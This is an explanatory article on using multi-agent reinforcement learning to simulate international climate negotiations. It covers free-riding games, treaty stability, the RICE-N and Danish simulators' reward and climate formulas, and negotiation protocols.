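# Simulating international climate negotiations with multi-agent reinforcement learning: what the models capture and what they miss

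## The climate cooperation problem and why researchers give it to learning agents

In international climate negotiations, governments bargain over how far each will cut its greenhouse gas emissions. Since 2022, researchers have been simulating these talks with "country agents", computer programs that each make all the decisions for one simulated country or region and learn by trial and error which decisions earn higher rewards. The method is called multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) because several agents learn at the same time, each for its own benefit. The main simulators are RICE-N, released in 2022, and a family of environments from the Technical University of Denmark, which added negotiation in October 2026. Researchers use them to study when country agents start cutting emissions together and which rules for making and enforcing agreements lead them to do so.

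The simulations model an old problem called free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts while making few of its own. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so a country that avoids emitting it pays the whole cost but gets only its own share of the benefit. The country therefore stops cutting earlier than would be best for all countries together. An essay in The New York Review of Books attributes slow progress on climate partly to the commonly cited causes (an ill-informed public, industry lobbying, high costs and delayed benefits) but identifies free-riding as the fundamental one.

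### A game of two countries

Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, give a version of the problem that is small enough to solve by hand. There are N identical countries, each with an output of 1. Each picks a mitigation rate μ, the share of its emissions that it avoids, from 0 to 1. Avoiding them costs γμ², which makes the first cuts cheap and the last ones expensive. The remaining emissions, 1 − μ, go into a shared atmosphere. Temperature in this game is simply the sum of everyone's emissions, and every country loses 2β for each unit of it. Country i therefore ends up with

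payoff of i = 1 − γμᵢ² − 2βN + 2β(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_N)

The third term is the damage each country would suffer if nobody cut emissions, and the last term is the damage that all the cuts together prevent. With N = 2, β = 0.09 and γ = 0.3, the payoff is 0.64 − 0.3μᵢ² + 0.18(μ₁ + μ₂).

When a country raises its mitigation rate μ slightly, it gains 0.18 per unit in avoided damage, at a cost of 0.6μ per unit. A country deciding alone does best at μ = 0.3, where the two are equal. The other country's rate affects neither amount, so 0.3 is the best choice whatever the other country does. If both countries choose this way, each gets 0.721, for a joint payoff of 1.442. If a single planner chose for both, a unit of mitigation would count for 0.36, because it spares each country 0.18 in damage, and the best rate for each would be μ = 0.6. Each country would then get 0.748, for a joint payoff of 1.496.

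Both countries prefer the second outcome. The trouble shows when one of them considers going back to 0.3 by itself. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B chooses 0.3 | B chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0.3 | 0.721, 0.721 | 0.775, 0.694 |
| A chooses 0.6 | 0.694, 0.775 | 0.748, 0.748 |

A does better in the top row whichever column B picks. A country that drops to 0.3 while its partner stays at 0.6 gets 0.775, which is more than it would get if both stayed at 0.6, and its partner gets less than it would if both chose 0.3. If the countries can choose only these two rates, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

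A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent can gain by changing its own, and here the only one is (0.3, 0.3). An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one agent without harming another. The pair (0.3, 0.3) is not Pareto-optimal, since both countries do better at (0.6, 0.6), which is. A Pareto-optimal outcome can still be unfair. In this game, country A at 0.45 and country B at 0.9 is also Pareto-optimal, with payoffs of about 0.82 for A and 0.64 for B, but B would sensibly refuse it because it gets 0.721 without a deal.

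Adding countries widens the gap between the self-interested rate and the best joint rate until the joint rate reaches its ceiling of 1. The self-interested rate is β/γ regardless of the number of countries, N, while the best joint rate is N times that, up to the ceiling. Adding a third identical country leaves the self-interested rate at 0.3 and raises the best joint rate to 0.9.

Game theorists disagree about whether real emissions follow this pattern. Some see a coordination problem, in which countries would willingly cut emissions if they trusted the rest to do the same. Others see a game of Chicken, in which each country would rather the other made the cuts but would make them itself if the alternative were that nobody did. In *The Strategic Dynamics of the Anthropocene*, Banihashemi, Storm and Barfuss (2026) modelled two emitting blocs that learn over time how far to put carbon-intensive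 growth first, and looked at which game best reproduced carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2022. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, which both contain a temptation to free-ride, generally fitted well, but the coordination game did not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model holds the carbon released per unit of uncooperative behaviour constant for the whole period, so it has to treat industrialisation and every change of technology as changes in the blocs' behaviour.

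### What older models assume about behaviour

The two countries above have no way to sign an agreement. Economists who study treaties add that option but assume that no third party can enforce the treaty, a constraint that Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats as the essential feature of such agreements. Keeping the treaty therefore has to be in each member's own interest.

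The usual model has two stages, according to the literature review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026). First, each country decides whether to join the treaty. Then the members set their emissions to maximise their total payoff, while each outsider sets its emissions to maximise its own payoff. The treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

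We can apply this test to the payoff formula from the two-country game. With two countries, the treaty sets both rates at 0.6. If one leaves, the treaty ends, both countries fall back to 0.3, and the leaver's payoff drops from 0.748 to 0.721. The treaty therefore holds because the partner now reacts to the exit, even though (0.6, 0.6) was not a Nash equilibrium before. With three countries, the treaty rate is 0.9, and a leaver gets exactly what it had as a member, 0.703. With four, the treaty rate reaches its maximum of 1, and each member gets 0.700. A country that leaves gets 0.793, since the remaining three still cut by 0.9 and it benefits from their cuts while doing little itself, so the treaty of four breaks up.

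This mechanism explains why agreements in Barrett's models do little to improve on the uncooperative outcome when many countries share the resource. Grabisch and colleagues report that, in the early literature as a whole, typically only two or three countries join an agreement. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) combined theory with an empirical model and similarly found that, without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable coalitions are those that cut emissions very little.

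The finding depends heavily on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. In the standard model, it expects the others to keep cooperating. A second tradition, which borrows from cooperative game theory, assumes that a single exit destroys the whole agreement. In the four-country example, the leaver would then get 0.469 instead of the 0.793 it gets under the standard assumption, so no country would leave. The same treaty is therefore unstable under the first assumption and stable under the second, and neither assumption is based on observed decisions. Grabisch and colleagues describe later models that fall in between, in which countries foresee a chain of further exits or entries, or membership changes as pollution builds up. One of these, from 2010, produces stable coalitions of many sizes, including all countries, depending on its parameters. Treaty theory is therefore not always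 static or pessimistic.

Treaty models tend to reduce the climate to a damage term or a single stock of pollution, while integrated assessment models represent it in more detail. They link an economy to a climate, so that output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. DICE, an early and influential example, treats the world as one region. In *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*, Nordhaus and Yang (1996) divided the world into several regions in a model named RICE, the ancestor of RICE-N. They found that cooperative strategies cut emissions far more than uncooperative ones.

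These models represent little of how people and governments behave. Banihashemi and colleagues write that they typically reduce human agency to one abstract planner who chooses optimally. RICE is a partial exception, since it also solves for what regions do when each acts alone. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022), which introduced RICE-N, points to a related gap in the scenarios used by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. People write each region's climate measures into those scenarios by hand, without testing whether a self-interested government would carry them out.

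Madani (2013), in *Modeling international climate change negotiations more responsibly*, doubted that simple games could fill that gap. He was responding to an article that analysed climate diplomacy through 25 games, each with two players and two options. He accepted that every model simplifies, but argued that "some models are too simple to provide useful policy advice". Zhang and colleagues cite him for four things that such games lack: more than two parties, players with several goals that may conflict, a climate and behaviour that change over time, and differences between the players. The two-country game above lacks all four, so it can show an incentive but is useless for advising a government.

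Researchers turned to MARL to supply what both kinds of model leave out. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, the Danish paper that added negotiation, Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026) argue that a repeated game with sanctions captures the basic logic of free-riding but becomes too complex to solve once commitments build up over time, each country has several decisions to make, and warming responds to emissions late and unevenly. They instead let agents play and see what the agents learn. The simulation then shows how a country reacts when another leaves, which the treaty models had to assume.

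Using learning agents is a real gain, but it replaces an assumption about how agents reason with one about how they learn. Learning alone also does not answer Madani. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report an experiment in which four identical countries make agreements in pairs, and they present it as a contribution to method rather than a prediction about real talks.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over the whole run, which here is a span of simulated years.

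The textbook description of the single-agent case has five parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward, and a discount factor. The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, so that the agent maximises r₁ + d·r₂ + d²·r₃ + …. The choice of d matters a great deal for a slow problem such as climate. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues use 0.999, at which a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 90 percent of its weight. At 0.95 it would keep less than 1 percent, and warming late in the century would have almost no effect on the total the agent maximises.

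With several agents, the description becomes a Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on what all of them did. An agent may see the whole state or only part of it, so researchers distinguish the state from an agent's observation. In the Danish environment, every agent sees the temperature, the year, each country's emissions and the agreements in force. It then chooses its climate measures and receives a reward that falls as climate damage and the cost of those measures rise.

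Economists have long solved such problems by dynamic programming, which works out the best action for every state but needs the full rules of the environment in advance. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning needs only a simulator to practise in, so it can handle problems too large for dynamic programming. But it gives up most guarantees. Training is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and it can end in a poor policy without any sign of failure.

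Two training algorithms recur in the climate simulations. The first, A2C (advantage actor-critic), trains two neural networks, an "actor" and a "critic". The actor takes in the observation and gives a probability for each possible action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. After a stretch of simulated time, the algorithm compares the reward received with the critic's estimate. It makes an action more probable in similar situations if the action led to more reward than estimated, and less probable if it led to less. The critic's estimates also improve during training.

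PPO (proximal policy optimisation) works on the same principle but limits how far the policy moves on each batch of data. Without that limit, one lucky run can push an A2C policy a long way in a bad direction. PPO stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20 percent, from its value when the data was gathered. This lets PPO use each batch for several updates. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues train with PPO, while the competition built around RICE-N gave its entrants learners based on A2C.

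Each algorithm optimizes its own agent's reward and doesn't search for an equilibrium or a fair outcome. In the two-country game, a country that moves from 0.6 to 0.3 raises its payoff by 0.027 whatever the other does. The simulators need negotiation because we should expect two such learners to drift towards 0.3 if they have no way to make a deal.

Learning is also harder when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment includes the others, and they keep changing. Heitzig and colleagues compare this to chasing a moving target, and suspect it is one reason their own learners failed to reach 0.6 even under rules that made 0.6 an equilibrium. The problem is especially bad in bargaining, where an agent that learns to make a good offer gains nothing until the others have learned to accept it, and by then it may have stopped making it.

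### Two reasons to run the experiment

Much of the interest in these simulators comes from people who study artificial agents for their own sake. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) named this field cooperative AI and defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It includes building machines that can cooperate, making tools that help people cooperate, and studying cooperation itself. They asked in particular for more work on mixed-motive settings, where interests partly conflict and trust, deception and commitment matter. They also listed climate change among the relevant global problems.

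Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) states the aim more narrowly and in terms closer to treaty economics. Tewolde takes the agents' goals as given, because whoever runs a platform where AI agents meet may have no control over them, and looks for ways to redesign the interaction so that cooperating becomes rational for a selfish agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, also starts from agents with different owners sharing digital infrastructure, and argues that making each model safe separately is not enough. More cooperation is not always better because, as Tewolde notes, agents can also collude at the expense of outsiders.

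Researchers disagree somewhat over what "cooperation" should cover. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) define it as the process by which a society steers towards good equilibria and away from bad ones, and they object to treating it as a task that a single agent can solve. On that view, cooperation in the plain two-country game becomes possible only once a negotiating procedure creates more equilibria, because the game has only one to begin with.

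A simulated climate negotiation can therefore serve as a model of countries or as a test of artificial agents. To learn about countries, a researcher needs costs, damages and choices that resemble those of real governments, and uses the learning algorithm only to find out what a sensible government would do. Someone studying artificial agents is examining the algorithm itself, with the climate as a demanding setting for it. Realistic damages then matter less, and it matters more whether small networks trained from scratch behave anything like the AI agents that companies deploy, most of which are built on large language models.

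Climate economists and researchers who study artificial agents can interpret the same result differently. Suppose two country agents miss a deal that would have left both better off. A climate economist would probably blame the training algorithm, for example A2C, and try a better one, since real governments do not use such algorithms to negotiate. A researcher who studies artificial agents would treat the missed deal itself as the finding.

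## How a country agent's choices become its reward

Two country agents count as missing a deal only if both would have earned more reward from it, so the reward formula matters as much as the learning algorithm. Whoever writes the formula decides how much warming lowers a country's reward and how much future rewards are discounted. According to Rawat, economists put most of their effort into estimating people's goals and how the world works from data, while engineers usually take both as given and look for the best policy. The climate simulators take the engineers' approach, although they borrow many of their formulas from economists.

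RICE-N calculates the reward by way of a small world economy. The Danish environment has no economy and simply adds up costs.

### One five-year step in RICE-N

RICE-N splits the world into 27 regions, each with its own agent, and moves forward five years at a time for a century. Any negotiation comes at the start of a step. Each agent then chooses:

- a savings rate, which is the share of its output that it invests
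- a mitigation rate
- how much it would like to import from each other region
- the most it is willing to export
- a tariff on each other region's goods

The functions that turn these choices into a reward are in Salesforce and Mila's *rice_helpers.py* (2022), part of the code that the software company and the Montreal AI institute published with RICE-N. The calculation starts with production, Y, which depends on capital, labour and a productivity term that grows on a preset schedule. Capital comes from investment in earlier steps, so an agent's choices now cannot change Y until the next step. Damage and mitigation costs then reduce production to output, Q:

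Q = Y × 1/(1 + a₁T + a₂T^a₃) × (1 − bμ^θ)

The fraction containing T, the warming so far, is the share of output left after climate damage, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are constants. The bracket containing μ, the mitigation rate, is the share left after paying for mitigation. The constant b is the share of output a region would pay to avoid all its emissions, and the exponent θ is above 1, which makes the last cuts the most expensive.

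As an invented example, suppose a region produces $10 trillion a year, warming costs it 2 percent of that, b is 8 percent and θ is 3. Avoiding half its emissions then costs 0.08 × 0.5³, or 1 percent of output, while avoiding all of them costs 8 percent. If it avoids half, its output is $10 trillion × 0.98 × 0.99, or about $9.70 trillion.

The region's emissions are σ(1 − μ)Y, plus a preset amount from land use. The factor σ is the carbon released per unit of production, and it falls over time whatever the agents do. The emissions enter a carbon cycle with three boxes (the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean), and fixed fractions of the carbon move between boxes at every step. Atmospheric carbon traps heat in proportion to its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount. Temperature lags behind the carbon because the ocean also absorbs heat. Agents control only carbon dioxide,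 because the warming effect of everything else follows another preset schedule.

Meanwhile the region divides up its output. If it saves 20 percent and exports $0.76 trillion, it invests $1.94 trillion and keeps $7.00 trillion of home goods to consume. It also consumes imports, which the simulator limits by what partners will export and by what the region can afford. A rule that economists call an Armington aggregate combines the two into total consumption, C:

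C = (w·Hʳ + v₁·F₁ʳ + v₂·F₂ʳ + …)^(1/r)

H is the quantity of home goods, F₁ and F₂ are the quantities from each partner, and the weights w, v₁ and v₂ measure how much the region likes each kind. The exponent r lies between 0 and 1 and makes goods from different places imperfect substitutes. With a single partner and both weights and r at 0.5, ten units of home goods alone count as 2.5, nine home units and one foreign unit count as 4, and five of each count as 5. A tariff reduces the foreign quantity that counts for the region imposing it.

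The agent's reward is the region's utility:

U = P × [(C/P + 1)^(1−α) − 1] / (1 − α)

P is the population in billions, so with C in trillions of dollars, C/P is consumption per head in thousands of dollars. The number α sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. At α = 1.5, utility per head is 1.00 at $3,000, 1.33 at $8,000 and 1.50 at $15,000, so the rise from $8,000 to $15,000 adds half as much utility as the smaller rise from $3,000 to $8,000. The 1 next to C/P is a programming fix, described in the code as a "small number added to handle consumption blow-up". Without it, utility would fall towards minus infinity as consumption approached zero. Its effect is large for a poor region. At $1,000 a head and α = 1.5, an extra dollar adds only about a third as much utility as it would without the fix.

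A mitigating region therefore loses consumption at once, while the reduced warming comes in later steps and benefits all 27 regions.

### Which choices affect the climate

In 2023, a competition invited teams to design negotiation protocols for RICE-N. *AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings* (2023) lists a Dutch team called Below Sea Level first in each of the first two tracks. In the team's critique of the simulator, *AI4GCC*, Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) replaced the learning agents with fixed actions that were the same for every region throughout a run. Trying every combination of five kinds of action at ten levels each took 100,000 runs.

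Each run received the competition's two scores, a climate index and an economic index based on output. The 100,000 runs produced only 100 distinct pairs of scores, one for each pair of savings and mitigation rates. Changing imports, exports or tariffs affected neither score.

In the model's formulas, trade can change an agent's reward but does not directly affect the climate. Emissions depend on production and the mitigation rate, and production depends on capital, which depends on savings and output. Trade enters only afterwards, in the calculation of what the region consumes, and consumption has no effect on capital or carbon.

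Tariffs could still reduce emissions indirectly, if a region cut its emissions to avoid them. Runs with fixed actions cannot test this, because the agents in them don't react to anything. The effect would also require tariffs to hurt the regions they target, and Renting and colleagues found in separate tests that RICE-N's tariffs did not.

### The Danish environment

*Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built with the European Environment Agency. The simulator runs in yearly steps from 2016 to 2050. Each year, every agent sets its effort to 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three kinds of mitigation: clean energy, methane, and farming and land use. The agent also chooses how much to spend on adaptation, such as flood defences, which reduces the harm from warming but not the warming itself.

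In RICE-N, a region with a mitigation rate of 1 emits nothing from production in that step, whereas an effort of 1 in the Danish environment slows the growth of emissions. A year of full effort on energy leaves a country's fossil carbon dioxide emissions 5 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and the reduction persists. After 35 years of full effort, these emissions are at 0.95³⁵, or about 17 percent, of their baseline, which comes from a middle-of-the-road scenario called SSP2-4.5.

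The yearly reward is minus one tenth of the sum of three costs:

- damage: c × 0.003 × T⁴ × (1 − A)
- mitigation: for each kind, a cost coefficient times the square of the effort
- adaptation: a cost coefficient times the amount spent

Here c is the country's sensitivity to warming and A is the protection it has built up through adaptation. This protection decays by 5 percent a year and cannot exceed a ceiling, which is 0.5 in the larger of the paper's two experiments. A country that spends the maximum every year reaches that ceiling in eight years and halves its damage. Adaptation protects only the country that pays for it, so other countries cannot free-ride on it.

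| | RICE-N (2022) | Danish environment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | five years | one year |
| Length of a run | 100 years | 35 years, plus 15 years of damage at the end |
| Agents choose | savings, mitigation, imports, exports, tariffs | effort on energy, methane and land use; adaptation |
| Emissions under their control | carbon dioxide | carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulphur dioxide |
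| If a country stops mitigating | its emissions return at once to the no-mitigation level | past reductions remain |
| Climate damage | reduces output | reduces the reward directly |
| Reward | utility from consumption | minus the sum of costs |

The coefficients determine whether the agents face a cooperation problem. In Lassen and colleagues' smaller experiment, four identical agents have c = 100, and a year of full effort on energy lowers an agent's reward by 0.001. At 1.5 degrees of warming, each agent loses 100 × 0.003 × 1.5⁴, or about 1.52, to damage every year. Full effort is therefore worthwhile for an agent if it reduces that agent's own future damage by more than 0.001, which is less than a thousandth of one year's damage. A selfish agent has little reason to free-ride under these settings, so the experiment tests the climate calculation rather than the agents' ability to cooperate.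 When Moll-Elsborg and colleagues later added negotiation, they chose settings in which a country gains by doing less than the others.

In the larger experiment, which has ten agents with different coefficients, Lassen and colleagues report that adaptation stayed close to zero. This is puzzling because, by their published coefficients, adaptation would have saved several agents far more than it cost. One of them has c = 1,000, so at 1.5 degrees it loses about 15 a year. Spending the maximum on adaptation would eventually halve that loss and cost 0.008 a year. Perhaps the agents failed to learn to adapt, which is plausible because the researchers designed this experiment to give weak learning signals. But the maximum spending level is only 0.08, so even maximum spending might be described as "close to zero" on a scale that runs to 1.

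### A fast copy of a climate model

The Danish environment uses CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model from the Norwegian research centre CICERO, to turn yearly emissions of 40 gases and other pollutants into a global temperature. RICE-N's three boxes cannot represent the differences between these pollutants. Methane, for example, lasts about a decade in the air and carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, while sulphur pollution from burning coal cools the planet for a few months. A country that closes coal plants thus loses some cooling straight away. A learning agent that tries clean energy may at first pay for it and also face slightly more warming, which makes the long-term benefit harder to discover.

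CICERO-SCM takes about 0.4 seconds to calculate one year, which is too slow for training agents that may need ten million practice steps. Lassen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate it. They generated 20,000 emission pathways for 2015 to 2075 by varying the yearly growth of the emissions under the agents' control by up to 7.5 percent either way, and ran CICERO-SCM on all of them. The network learned to predict each year's temperature from that year's emissions and those of the previous 65 years. Since agents can change growth by at most about 5 percent a year, their choices should stay within the range of the training data.

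The best surrogate network was typically wrong by about 0.0004 degrees on pathways held back from training. It calculated a year more than 1,000 times faster than CICERO-SCM. Training also includes work that the surrogate doesn't speed up, so the average time for a full environment step fell by a smaller factor of 137, from 218 to 1.6 milliseconds. At those speeds, ten million steps would take 25 days with CICERO-SCM and about four and a half hours with the surrogate.

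A small average error does not guarantee that agents will learn the same policies, because learning algorithms are good at exploiting flaws in a simulator. In the four-agent experiment, Lassen and colleagues trained agents with both the surrogate and CICERO-SCM and got matching policies. With ten agents, training on CICERO-SCM would have taken too long, so they took 1,000 emission pathways that had come up during training with the surrogate, ran them through CICERO-SCM, and ranked them by total warming under each model. The rankings agreed almost perfectly. The best network had a Kendall's τ of 0.997, which means that about 0.15 percent of all pairs of pathways were ranked in a different order by the two models.

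The check is reassuring about large differences between pathways, but an agent learns from small ones. The smallest country in the ten-agent experiment has 1 percent of world emissions, so a year of full effort on energy lowers the world's fossil carbon dioxide by about 0.05 percent. By a rough calculation from the IPCC's estimate of 0.45 degrees of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, this prevents about 0.0002 degrees of warming over 20 years. The best network's typical error on the replayed pathways was the same size. The error may not matter, because errors on two nearly identical pathways probably mostly cancel out, but a ranking of 1,000 varied pathways cannot show whether they do. Lassen and colleagues say that they have not proved the policies equivalent.

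Moll-Elsborg and colleagues use the surrogate for longer runs, which go to 2085 and then add 15 years of damage. The original training data stopped at 2075, and their paper gives no accuracy figures for the added years.

Surrogates can be box models instead of neural networks. In *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics*, Eftekhari, Folini and colleagues (2024) developed fast carbon-cycle models made of boxes, including a three-box version comparable to the one in DICE-2016. These models conserve key physical quantities by design, whereas a neural network only learns to match temperatures. They are also easier to inspect.

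### What the damage curve does to the incentive to cut

In the Danish environment, damage rises with the fourth power of warming. DICE has traditionally used a square. With damage at 1.5 degrees set to 1, the two curves compare as follows:

| Warming | Damage with a square | Damage with a fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 degrees | 1 | 1 |
| 2 degrees | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 degrees | 4 | 16 |
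| 4 degrees | 7.1 | 51 |

The exponent also changes how countries respond to one another. In the two-country game, damage rose in a straight line with emissions, so a country's best mitigation rate was 0.3 whatever the other country did. When damage depends on the fourth power of warming, T, the damage a country avoids by preventing a little warming is proportional to T³. If other countries' cuts lower warming from 2 degrees to 1.5, the country's own cuts are worth (1.5/2)³, or 42 percent, of what they were. With a square, the figure is 75 percent. A steep damage curve gives every country a stronger reason to avoid a very hot world, but also a reason to cut less when others cut more, which moves the game some way towards Chicken.

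Lassen and colleagues describe their environment as deliberately stylised, so the fourth power is best treated as an assumption. Economists also disagree on the right curve. Renting and colleagues object that in DICE, 5 degrees of warming reduces the world's output by only about 5 percent, which they find implausible for a catastrophic change in climate. They point to Weitzman's alternative, which sets no limit on how bad the climate can get, and to work by Burke and co-authors that estimates damage from historical data. They also mention an approach in which governments choose a temperature limit and concentrate on staying below it. A simulator could imitate this by deducting a large amount from the reward once warming passes the limit.

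The choice of damage function can change a model's conclusion. Altiorem, an online library of sustainable finance research, summarises a study that put a new damage function into the 2023 version of DICE. The new function included worldwide weather shocks, whose effects spread between countries through trade and supply chains. The level of warming that maximised the model's measure of welfare fell from 2.7 to 1.7 degrees.

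### Discounting and the end of the run

The reward also depends on how heavily damage decades away counts against costs today. In the 2000s, the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about this. Stern's review for the British government discounted future welfare by 0.1 percent a year, largely on the ethical ground that future people matter as much as present ones, while Nordhaus used 1.5 percent to match observed market behaviour. The Danish discount factor of 0.999 a year is almost exactly equivalent to Stern's rate. Welfare 100 years away keeps about 90 percent of its weight at that rate, compared with 23 percent at Nordhaus's.

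RICE-N's utility function adds a further discount. If people become richer, an extra dollar adds less to their utility, so a dollar of damage counts for less. If consumption per head doubles in 50 years, α is 1.5 and the discount rate is 1.5 percent, a dollar of damage in year 50 counts for about 17 cents today. The Danish reward ignores consumption, so the same damage keeps 95 percent of its weight.

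Reinforcement learning researchers often lower the discount factor because agents learn more easily when they look less far ahead. A value chosen to make training easier can therefore also become an assumption about how patient governments are. Zhang and colleagues also give every region the same discount factor, which leaves out differences in patience between governments.

Agents ignore anything that happens after the run ends, however patient they are. In the last step of RICE-N, a region that mitigates pays the cost and gets none of the benefit. It has no reason to invest either, since the new capital would only produce something in the next step. The ending can also undermine cooperation earlier on. If countries keep their promises only because they fear retaliation, they have no reason to keep them in the last step, since no one can retaliate afterward. Everyone can then expect promises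 to be broken in that step regardless, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone in the step before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step. Learning agents don't necessarily reason this way, but the Danish agents observe the year, so they can learn to behave differently near the end.

Lassen and colleagues reduce the problem by adding 15 years of future damage to the last reward. They calculate this damage by assuming that emissions grow at the baseline rate after 2050 and that past adaptation wears off. This gives agents a reason to mitigate in the final year, but a weaker one for carbon dioxide than for methane. Fifteen years captures most of the effect of cutting methane but only part of the effect of cutting carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries.

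Renting and colleagues extended the RICE-N simulation to 200 and 300 years and trained agents without a negotiation protocol. Damage without any mitigation rose from about 8.5 percent of output in the standard version to about 13 and 22 percent respectively, but the agents mitigated no more than before. The team concluded that warming has little effect on a region's reward.

Free-riding could produce the same result. Damage of 22 percent is 2.6 times as high as 8.5 percent, but a typical region still gets only about one twenty-seventh of the benefit of its own cuts. Discounting could also explain it. At a factor of 0.95 per five-year step, for example, damage 200 years away keeps only 13 percent of its weight.

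The runs with fixed actions help to decide between these explanations. Every region took the same actions in these runs, so none could free-ride, yet the highest reward came with a climate index of only 0.33 on a scale where higher is better. This supports Renting and colleagues' explanation, at least for the standard century-long run, because deep cuts lowered rewards even when all regions made them together. Agents that negotiate deep cuts in that run of this version of RICE-N are therefore lowering their own rewards, and failing to reach such a deal is no evidence that they are bad at cooperating.

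### Mitigation costs that ignore past investment

In RICE-N, the cost of mitigation depends only on the current mitigation rate and the date. Renting and colleagues object that real costs come mostly at the start. A wind farm is expensive to build but cheap to run, so a country that has halved its emissions should pay much less to keep them there than a country starting from nothing pays to reach the same level. In RICE-N, both pay the same. Costs also fall over time on a preset schedule, whether or not anyone invests, which gives agents a reason to wait. Renting and colleagues recommend a correction to DICE by Grubb, Wieners and Yang, in which part of the cost depends on how fast mitigation changes, so early investment makes later cuts cheaper. Wieners is a member of both teams.

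This affects what a country gains by breaking an agreement. A RICE-N region that has avoided half its emissions for 50 years can stop, save the full cost immediately, and start again later at no extra cost. A real country that has already built wind farms would save little by switching them off. The simulator therefore probably overstates the incentive to abandon an agreement after the first few years.

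The Danish environment also bases costs on current effort alone, but the effects of that effort last longer. A country that makes a full effort on energy for ten years and then stops still emits 40 percent less fossil carbon dioxide than its baseline. Its partners keep the benefit of those cuts and lose only further progress, so a broken promise does less harm than in RICE-N, where the emissions return at once.

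Wozny and Acar, two of the critics, later became co-authors of RICE-N's 2025 version. The changes Zhang and colleagues announce there concern negotiation. They compare runs without negotiation to runs under two protocols, a bilateral one and a new one called Basic Club. Both protocols reduce warming considerably, for a small drop in production. The drop suggests that cutting emissions still costs more than the damage it prevents within the simulated period. Renting and colleagues' figures describe the earlier version, and only repeating their tests would show how far the newer one shares its weaknesses.

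### One objective or several

Both simulators reduce everything a country cares about to a single number. RICE-N converts warming into lost output, which fixes in advance how much consumption a region will give up to avoid a tenth of a degree. This does not address Madani's complaint about conflicting goals.

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) keeps the goals separate. Its framework, JUSTICE, uses several agents to represent the people and institutions that shape climate measures, and it scores results on each objective. This produces a set of policies instead of a single best one. Suppose policy A gives consumption of 100 and warming of 2.4 degrees, B gives 97 and 2.0 degrees, and C gives 96 and 2.1 degrees. C is worse than B on both counts, so we can discard it. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, here across objectives instead of agents. Biswas and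 colleagues look for Pareto-optimal policies that are also equitable, and present the trade-offs to policymakers, who decide between them.

JUSTICE also has a better climate model than RICE-N. It uses FaIR, a simple climate model that economists have started to adopt too. *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023) describes a test version of DICE-2023 that includes it. Lassen and colleagues point out that JUSTICE still has only a few agents, each with a small set of choices and control over only carbon dioxide. Separate objectives don't remove free-riding either, since a country that cares about warming for its own sake still benefits when someone else pays to prevent it.

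## How agents make and accept proposals

The rewards described so far give a selfish country agent little reason to cut emissions deeply on its own. A negotiation protocol lets it offer cuts in exchange for cuts by other countries. In a proposal, a country states what it would do and what it wants in return. Acceptance makes those terms apply, and the resulting obligation is called a commitment. RICE-N then enforces commitments by removing the choices that would break them, while the Danish environment can fine a country that breaks one.

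Some messages are what game theorists call cheap talk: signals that change neither the actions available to players nor the rewards for taking them. Cheap talk should have no effect in the two-country game, because each country's best mitigation rate is 0.3 whatever the other announces. It is more likely to help in games where each player would cooperate if sure that the other would too. Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, cites experiments in which cheap talk helped players coordinate in symmetric games of this kind, though less so in asymmetric ones. When Moll-Elsborg and colleagues set the fine to zero, their agreements also become cheap talk, because an accepted offer then affects neither actions nor rewards.

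Countries can also coordinate without exchanging messages. For example, two agents might each learn to keep cutting emissions as long as the other does. The 2025 version of the Danish environment had no negotiation, so its agents could coordinate only in this way. High mitigation rates therefore don't prove that a negotiation protocol works unless similar agents cut less without it.

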